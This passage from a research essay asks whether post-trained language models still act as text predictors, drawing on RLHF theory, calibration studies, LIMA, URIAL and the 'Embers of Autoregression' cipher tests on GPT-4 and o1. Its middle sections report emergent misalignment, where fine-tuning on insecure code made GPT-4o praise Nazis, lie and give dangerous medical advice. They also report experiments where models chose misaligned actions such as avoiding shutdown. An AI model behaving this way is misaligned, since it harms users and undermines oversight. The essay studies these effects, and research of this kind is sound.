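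A supporter of the label "predictor" could use the Bayesian reading to say that InstructGPT predicts what a text would be, given that people would rate it highly. Korbak and colleagues lean this way. They argue that the KL term accounts for the method's success, because reinforcement learning without it degrades the text, while a related method that minimises a KL divergence without being reinforcement learning works well. This is decent evidence about which training methods work, but much weaker evidence about what the network computes. Any distribution that gives some probability to the same texts as the reference model is the optimum for some reward under the KL penalty, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. So "predicts well-rated text" and "seeks high ratings while staying close to normal text" describe the same probabilities.

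Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It does not explain, for example, why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### Whether an assistant still predicts ordinary text

A more direct approach is to compare the losses of the assistant and its base model on the same text. For the training prompts, the two-answer example suggests that if the reference model matches real text, any reward that distinguishes between responses will make the optimum a worse predictor of that text, as the last column of the table shows. The formula does not cover text unrelated to those prompts, so we need to measure the losses there.

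Ouyang and colleagues report in an appendix that when they used four pretraining examples per rollout instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose as training went on. So reinforcement learning was making InstructGPT worse at predicting text, even while part of each update trained it to predict.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with assistants that developers had made from them. It measured their losses on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chatbots. The assistants consistently predicted the text less well than their base models, even on the chatbot conversations, which resemble what post-training prepared them for. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, so the ability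 was not trivial to recover.

A higher loss could just mean that the assistants were overconfident while still ranking the next words in the right order. Li and colleagues checked this with LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the model has to supply the last word, by counting how many wrong words each Llama 2 model ranked above the correct one.

| Llama 2 model | Correct last word | Wrong words ranked higher, on average |
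|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B, assistant | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, assistant | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The rankings did get worse, so overconfidence is not the whole explanation. But the larger assistant lost only about one percentage point in accuracy and still gets two-thirds of these words right, which suggests it can still predict text.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about reinforcement learning. The assistants had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which could account for part of the difference. They were trained on text in a conversation format, so an encyclopedia article without it is unusual input for them. The models are also old and had much less reinforcement learning than current assistants.

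The assistants became worse at predicting other people's text but better at predicting their own. An assistant gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text it had written, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of them on average. The researchers suggest that the assistants use such phrases as a kind of outline, because an agent can plan a long text only if it can roughly predict what it will write later.

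Base models did not show this behaviour. It is what one would expect of a model that tried to make its text predictable, but predictability was not part of the reward, and the formula for the optimum offers a simpler explanation than planning. Multiplying by exp(reward/β) concentrates probability on a few high-scoring responses whether or not the model plans. This would also explain why Li and colleagues found that base models predicted the assistants' text better than the assistants predicted theirs. In the two-answer example with β = 0.2, the average loss is 1.57 for the reference model on the trained model's answers and 2.92 for the trained model on the reference model's answers.

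### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can damage a model's calibration without reducing its accuracy. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. But the base model's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy much more closely than the post-trained model's did, so post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less useful as forecasts.

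Nakkiran and colleagues traced this loss of calibration by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third was significantly miscalibrated after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and generates no rollouts. They attribute this to the loss functions. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss, which rewards calibration, while DPO uses a loss that does not reward it. Pretraining presumably took nearly all the compute for all three models, so compute share could not have distinguished them.

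More recent assistants have the same problem. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap of 21 percentage points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling GPT-4o's confidence using an open pretrained model, Gemma 3 12B, as a guide reduced the gap to 7 points. Much of the damage to calibration may therefore be fairly uniform overconfidence, which is easier to undo than the poorer rankings that Li and colleagues found.

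Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR) can also move a model away from its base model's predictions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR made the base model's original solutions less probable, including the correct ones. But reinforcement learning can improve some kinds of prediction. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), reinforcement learning aimed at modelling an agent's environment raised a model's accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% when predicting a computer terminal's responses. This task is narrower than predicting arbitrary text, but the result suggests that the effect on prediction depends on what is rewarded as well as on how much reinforcement learning a model gets.

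## Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

Post-training used under 2% of InstructGPT's compute, yet it determined whether the model would write a story or a list of writing exercises. That suggests, contrary to premise 4, that a model gets its objective from whichever stage determines its behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is a good test of this rule because it uses almost no compute. If such a small stage can determine a model's behaviour, this rule and the compute-share rule lead to opposite conclusions about which stage the objective comes from.

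### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They used no reinforcement learning. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, and the model trained on them up to 15 times. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, which is few by current standards, this fine-tuning adds about 0.001% to the compute.

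Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with (April 2023 versions) | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

Ties count in LIMA's favour here, and workers usually preferred GPT-4 and Claude. But LIMA did better than a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They also checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

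To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. For example, LIMA's training data contained only single-turn exchanges, but the model could still hold a conversation over several turns, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

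Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably changes more than the format of a model's answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared base models fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems or 1,000 questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific models did far better on those tasks. Small datasets can change how well a model reasons, which a preference test on general prompts could easily miss. But a thousand maths problems are very few for teaching arithmetic from scratch, so these examples may also have worked mainly by drawing out abilities that the base model already had.

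### How often tuning changes the next token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same effect in individual token choices. They gave 1,000 prompts to a tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

The tuned model's token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about dog breeds, the key word, "Chihuahua", was already the base model's first choice. Lin and colleagues found similarly small differences for two other pairs of models, and the differences shrank as an answer went on.

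These percentages understate the effect of tuning, because the base model was always given the tuned model's text up to each position. If it had been generating the text itself, it would have diverged early. If the disagreements, at 22.3% of positions, were spread evenly, the first would come at the fourth or fifth token on average, and in practice they were concentrated near the start. After that, the base model might repeat the question or invent another one. A single token, such as "cannot" in a refusal, may also determine everything that comes after it.

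Lin and colleagues also tested URIAL, a method which puts instructions and three carefully styled examples before the user's question instead of tuning the base model. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat two tuned assistants, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

This is good evidence that the base models could already behave like assistants, but it poses a problem for the rule that the stage which fixes behaviour gives the model its objective. With URIAL, a prompt makes the model act as an assistant without any further training, and the same network goes back to continuing documents when the prompt is removed. A defender of the rule could say that tuning makes the behaviour a default. This matters to users, but it is a much smaller change than giving the model a new objective.

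### Emergent misalignment

LIMA's examples resemble the behaviour that the researchers wanted. Betley and colleagues (2025, later published in *Nature*) found that a small dataset can also have effects far outside its subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

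They also trained models on control datasets, including one of secure code and one of requests for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the secure and insecure sets on two OpenAI models and two Qwen models, and scored their answers to eight open-ended questions. All four models scored lower on alignment after training on the insecure code.

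Training on a few thousand short programs takes about the same compute whether or not they have security flaws, so the amount of compute can't explain why the insecure dataset makes a model praise Nazis and the secure control doesn't. The difference comes from the content of the data. The educational control shows this even more clearly, because its answers contain the same kind of insecure code and only the user's stated reason for wanting it changes.

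The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the same kind of open-ended questions. They asked again with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
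|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even the educational dataset, which had looked harmless, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

It is also hard to say which stage fixed the behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and their models passed the standard questions but were still misaligned when prompts contained code-related cues. The most recent stage therefore governed the answers to the standard questions, while an earlier stage still governed the responses to prompts with those cues. This is a problem for any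 criterion that assigns the whole model to a single stage, including one that chooses the most recent selection.

### Where the misaligned answers come from

The 6,000 programs contain nothing about Nazis or medicine, so the model must have learned what to say about them earlier. Wang and colleagues looked for the source inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice in subjects such as health and car maintenance. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

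Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening the most important one, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In pretraining documents, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for those most closely connected to these features, and found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a test question could help predict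 how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important features to form during pretraining. This biases their method, because the autoencoder describes every change in terms of features that occur in pretraining text and could miss something that fine-tuning created.

Two of their other experiments partly make up for this. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training, and it became about as misaligned, so the misalignment did not simply come from examples of what to refuse. They also used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This caused misalignment too, although the grader supplied only a score and no text to imitate. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning,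 which a score for bad advice seems unlikely to have taught them from scratch.

The effect may be less robust than these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment with narrow fine-tuning, and at first found that a handful of good examples removed it. That result depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the datasets. When the lengths were evened out, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The experiments also gave only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. These findings are a good reason to distrust any single number for how easily misalignment appears or disappears. They do less to weaken the claim that the content came from pretraining, since what the model says must come from somewhere even if the effect is brittle.

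### The persona selection model

LIMA and emergent misalignment both fit the idea that a small fine-tuning stage selects among ways of behaving that pretraining supplied, even though LIMA suggests that fine-tuning is superficial and emergent misalignment suggests that it can change a model's whole character. LIMA's examples selected a knowledgeable helper and the insecure code selected someone malicious, but the model had already learned how both kinds of people talk during pretraining.

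In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to many earlier writers. In their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate a wide range of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires modelling the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and they expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character.

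A simplified version with two possible characters shows why so few examples could be enough. Let x be a request for code and y the answer in the training data. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that the request alone says nothing about the character:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}$$

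Suppose the odds of the malicious character start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a helpful one to write the flawed code. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful programmer is just as likely to write it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The final odds depend on how likely each character was to begin with and how well each example distinguishes between them, and compute doesn't appear in the formula.

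This can't be quite right, because after 6,000 such examples the malicious character would be almost certain, while real models trained this way still give many good answers. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't quite support the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model. In a more realistic version, models would learn which character to use in which context, as the experiments with Python strings suggest.

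The internal evidence for persona selection is fairly good. Features found in base models mostly keep their meaning after post-training, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Researchers have also found a direction in assistants' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like a model is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones, which would make the evidence look better than it is.

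One of their experiments bears on the label "predictor". They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give it a probability question about dice (heads) or ask it for a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The text stops in the user's turn, just before the result, for the model to continue. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each side about 50%. An accurate predictor would have no reason to expect the coin to land in the Assistant's favour, so post-training seems to have changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against treating post-trained models as pure predictors. They also suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, which would not require the network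 to have goals of its own.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona account covers, since the network may also contain goal-directed processes that don't belong to any character. Reinforcement learning can certainly produce such processes. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give these processes more opportunity to develop, although they did not notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Compute could therefore matter to their account, because a long post-training stage can build such processes, but no particular share of training compute marks the point where post-training is no longer well described as selecting a persona.

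### Do models revert to their pretraining?

If fine-tuning only selects, we might expect models to revert easily to their pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that they do, because of the relative sizes of the datasets. This is about the closest research comes to supporting premise 4, though it concerns the amount of data rather than compute.

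The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a model with a lower prediction loss compresses text into less space. A model with limited parameters can't compress everything perfectly. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment training used a billion, one extra bit per token on the alignment data adds a billion bits in total, the same as a thousandth of a bit per token on the pretraining data. If new data then takes up some of the model's capacity, compressing the alignment data less well makes room with the smallest increase in total size.

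Ji and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Call the pretraining data D<sub>1</sub>, the alignment data D<sub>2</sub> and a small amount of new data D<sub>3</sub>. Let γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> measure how badly the model compresses the first two. Then:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion. As new data arrives, the model gets worse on the alignment data about k times as fast as on the pretraining data. In the example, k is 1,000.

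The theorem concerns the amount of data rather than compute. LIMA's training passed over the same 1,000 examples many times, and each pass used more compute without adding data. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, usually without most of the pretraining data in the later stages. It also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical weakness.

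Their experiments do follow the real order. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers always gave the lower training loss, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions. This is modest evidence that models resist being changed by fine-tuning, because some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327, and the loss also depends on how predictable each copy's answers are.

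The other experiment is more relevant. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. They repeated the experiment with copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Scores initially fell faster in copies with more pretraining.

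The TinyLlama result fits the view that compute share settles the objective, because more pretraining went with faster reversal. But it can't separate the effect of compute from that of data, since the model's size stayed the same and both grew together. A model with more pretraining may also learn faster from any new examples, whatever direction they push it in. A better test would be to fine-tune each copy towards a third style, unlike both its alignment training and its pretraining, and see whether it changed just as fast.

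Emergent misalignment also complicates the idea of reversion. When fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples made a misaligned GPT-4o pass the usual tests again, the model went back to behaving as an assistant rather than to continuing web pages. The most recent training, which used the smallest dataset, may be the easiest to undo.

### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

The best evidence that pretraining has a lasting influence comes from an experiment that kept the amount of pretraining fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave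 badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The second column covers scenarios for which they had written synthetic documents, and the third covers scenarios they had held back.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
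|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. So changing about 1% of the pretraining text still affected the model's behaviour after post-training.

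This result is about the content of training, not the share of compute. All four versions split their compute between the stages in the same way, so judging by compute share, they should have the same objective. Yet one picked the misaligned action almost four times as often as another. Tice and colleagues mention that pretraining takes most of the compute and data as a reason to expect early tendencies to last, but their experiment didn't vary either amount, so it can't confirm that reason.

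After post-training, the version that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the version trained on ordinary text, so the models didn't simply keep whatever they had read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Reading about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could still make these models broadly misaligned.

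Timing mattered more than quantity. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A version trained on such documents throughout pretraining, with about ten times as many of them, did so 13.2% of the time. That difference is much smaller than one would expect from the amount of data alone.

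Pretraining each version took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained each one only once. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent. Post-training was light, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning (0.7% as many as pretraining) and no reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The lasting influence of pretraining in these models is therefore weak evidence about models with far more reinforcement learning.

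## OpenAI's o1 and the errors that pretraining leaves behind

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company has not published how it divided o1's training compute between the stages, so outsiders can't check whether premise 3 is true of this model. The trace criterion doesn't require that figure, because it relies only on the model's mistakes.

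### Why probable answers should be easier

*Embers of Autoregression* uses the task a model was trained on to predict where it will fail. A model trained to predict web text should be better at producing text that is likely to appear on the web. This should hold even for tasks with a single right answer, such as reversing a list of words, where the probability of the answer has no bearing on whether it is correct.

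The argument uses Bayes' rule. Let x be the prompt and y a possible answer. The most probable answer given the prompt is the one that maximises the product on the right:

$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid x) = \arg\max_y P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

P(y) is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the prompt. P(x | y) is how well the prompt fits that answer. If only one answer fits the prompt, P(x | y) is zero for all the others and P(y) makes no difference. But a trained network only approximates the task, so it will treat several answers as possible, and P(y) will then make the more ordinary ones more likely. The researchers add in a footnote that they expect a model to behave as if it computed these two quantities, but don't claim that it actually does.

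A shift cipher shows how this works. In rot-13, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the reader shifts each letter back. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", which ends in "bja" when encoded. The researchers also made a version that ends in "owl", which becomes "bjy". Both words take three shifts to decode, and the first two are the same:

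| Encoded word | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bja | b → o | j → w | a → n | own |
| bjy | b → o | j → w | y → l | owl |

Given the second version, GPT-4 wrote "own". This could happen if "own" were 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, and the model's knowledge of the cipher favoured the correct word by 100 to 1. For "bja", the context and the cipher would both favour "own", making the odds 100,000 to 1. For "bjy", the cipher would favour "owl", but the odds would still be 10 to 1 for "own", which is wrong. If the model knew the cipher well enough to favour the correct word by 10,000 to 1, it would get both right.

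When the researchers changed one word of a sentence in this way, GPT-4 made this kind of substitution more often than it gave the right answer. They also compared ordinary sentences from a news site with scrambled sentences of similar length. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer on four tasks. In article swapping, the model must move each "a", "an" or "the" in front of the word before it.

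| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Article swapping | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4 could hardly decode the rot-10 cipher, and it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts this when the prompt gives the model almost no usable information, because the answer then depends almost entirely on P(y).

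The researchers also expected models to do better on tasks that are common in their training text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, which is rare online. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so going backwards does not explain its lower score on reverse alphabetical order.

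The method uses the length of training only to choose which stage to study. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain that they began with next-word prediction because that phase is much longer than instruction tuning. They conjecture that it therefore has more influence on the model. This conjecture resembles premise 4 but is weaker, and the experiments would be just as informative if it were false.

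### How o1 did on the same tests

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on a subset of these tasks. If the errors came from a training objective that reinforcement learning had replaced, they should have disappeared or at least stopped varying with the probability of the answer.

o1 made far fewer errors, but they followed the same pattern. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Accuracy also rose with the probability of the answer on Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal, as it did for the five earlier models in the comparison. o1 often did better than all of them, especially at article swapping.

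o1 was more accurate than GPT-4 on the cipher for both probable and improbable answers, but how the two models' sensitivity to probability compares depends on the measure. The accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers was slightly larger for o1, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. The difference in error rates was larger, with o1 wrong 6.6 times as often on improbable answers as on probable ones, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4. The "owl" example suggests an explanation. Better decoding first removes errors where the letters and context agree, so most of the remaining errors are where the two conflict. The models probably also differed in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

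OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users but reports how many tokens it took. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more of these "thinking tokens" when the answer was improbable. The token count can show that a problem was harder for the model even when the model solved it.

The effects of task frequency were much weaker than in earlier models. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both members of each pair. For instance, it was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time with the second letters, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3% in 2023. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder:

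- They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It then sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.
- They compared rot-13 with the rarer rot-12. o1 did about equally well on both when the answer was a probable sentence, but better on rot-13 when it was not.

It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not on the other three pairs.

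The researchers suggest two ways the effect could arise. The model might drift towards probable text while writing its reasoning, or it might prefer a line of reasoning because the answer at the end looks plausible. Some evidence for the first comes from GPT-4, which did not have o1's training. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) prompted GPT-4 to decode words one letter at a time and write down each step. Its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer, which could be a word like "mariner" or a nonsense string like "xcbrouw". When they gave it the same problem with numbers in place of letters, it was almost always right. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires, but the probability of the answer affected its results even when it wrote out the steps.

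### Replications on later reasoning models

o1-preview is two years old, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A limited search found no study that repeated the full set of tests on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. The o1 result is therefore evidence about an early reasoning model, and the effect could by now be smaller, or visible only on harder tasks.

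Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, come closest. They tested several models on shift ciphers with real English words and with random nonsense words. They included one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, but their main analysis concerns GPT-4o, which is not one. GPT-4o's accuracy at decoding was:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
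| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o may have memorised the encoded forms of common words. That is plausible for a shift of three, which is common in tutorials, but less convincing for the large gaps at shifts of six and nine, where the model would have seen fewer examples. A general preference for probable answers would explain the gaps at all three shifts. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, though, because there were only 25 texts of each kind.

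*When are likely answers right?* (2026) studies how the probability of a model's answer relates to its correctness, which is a different question. It also mostly leaves out reasoning models. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models often reached the token limit before answering, so the main experiments use the ordinary mode. Tests with long reasoning take a lot of compute, which may be partly why there are so few.

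### What a slip can show

Suppose a German speaker who has worked in English for twenty years writes "I have seen him yesterday". The sentence follows German grammar, so it is good evidence that she learned German first. But she was trying to write English, and nobody could work out from the slip how many hours she had spent on each language. *Embers of Autoregression* cites a related experiment by Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), who taught bilingual people to solve maths problems in one of their languages and found that they then solved such problems more effectively in that language than in the other. The training affected how well they did in each language, but they were trying to get the right answer in both.

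o1's errors support the same kind of conclusion. They are good evidence that next-token training still affects how well it performs, and weak evidence about what its computation is organised to achieve. The comparison with a person has a limit, because we can ask her what she meant to write. Asking a model is less reliable. When the *Embers* researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just got wrong, it gave every one of them 1 out of 10.

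The errors would be poor evidence of a prediction objective even if we knew that reinforcement learning had played no part in them. On a web page that showed the message in rot-13 and then its correct decoding, the next word after "a bridge of their" would be "owl". A perfect predictor would therefore write "owl", and so would a system whose only objective was to decode correctly. When GPT-4 writes "own", it fails at both prediction and decoding.

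A system that aimed only at correct answers could also make this mistake. If it sometimes misread letters, and most of the messages it decoded were sensible, leaning towards sensible sentences would help it get more of them right. People also lean towards sensible readings. In a study that *Embers* describes, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The researchers expect that people would also make mistakes like "own" for "owl" on their cipher test.

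Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the pattern directly. Its training problems mostly have sensible answers, such as a round number or a program written in the usual style, and few have a scrambled sentence as the answer. The model also starts with its pretrained habits when it generates rollouts, so the successful ones that training reinforces will mostly be fairly ordinary text. A preference for common strings could therefore come from both stages. To separate them, researchers could use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a base model on ciphers, one with ordinary sentences as answers and the other with random words. If both copies still favoured probable answers, that would suggest pretraining was the better explanation, whereas a preference in only the first copy would suggest the reinforcement-learning data was.

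The researchers say that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They don't expect a system's goal, by which they mean its training objective, to explain all its properties. In the o1 study, they conclude that a full account has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped the system. They think training in reasoning explains o1's high scores and training in next-word prediction explains its remaining sensitivity, although they could only say that o1 had "probably" had a substantial amount of next-word prediction training.

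*Embers* goes further in one place, recommending that we see a model that does maths as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". This is a reasonable way to come up with tests, and it led the researchers to failures that ordinary benchmarks would have missed. But the errors alone don't provide enough support for it as a description of the finished model. The journal version compares these errors to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Back pain is a sign of that history, even though the people who have it walk on two legs.

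The trace criterion can thus detect the influence of pretraining in a model whose compute split is secret, but it can't measure how large that influence is relative to reinforcement learning's. GPT-4 made many errors when it decoded letters and almost none when it solved the equivalent problem in numbers, even though its training history was the same in both cases. A later reasoning model that scored 100% on all these tasks might still have learned the alphabet, English spelling and the idea of a cipher from predicting text.

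## DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

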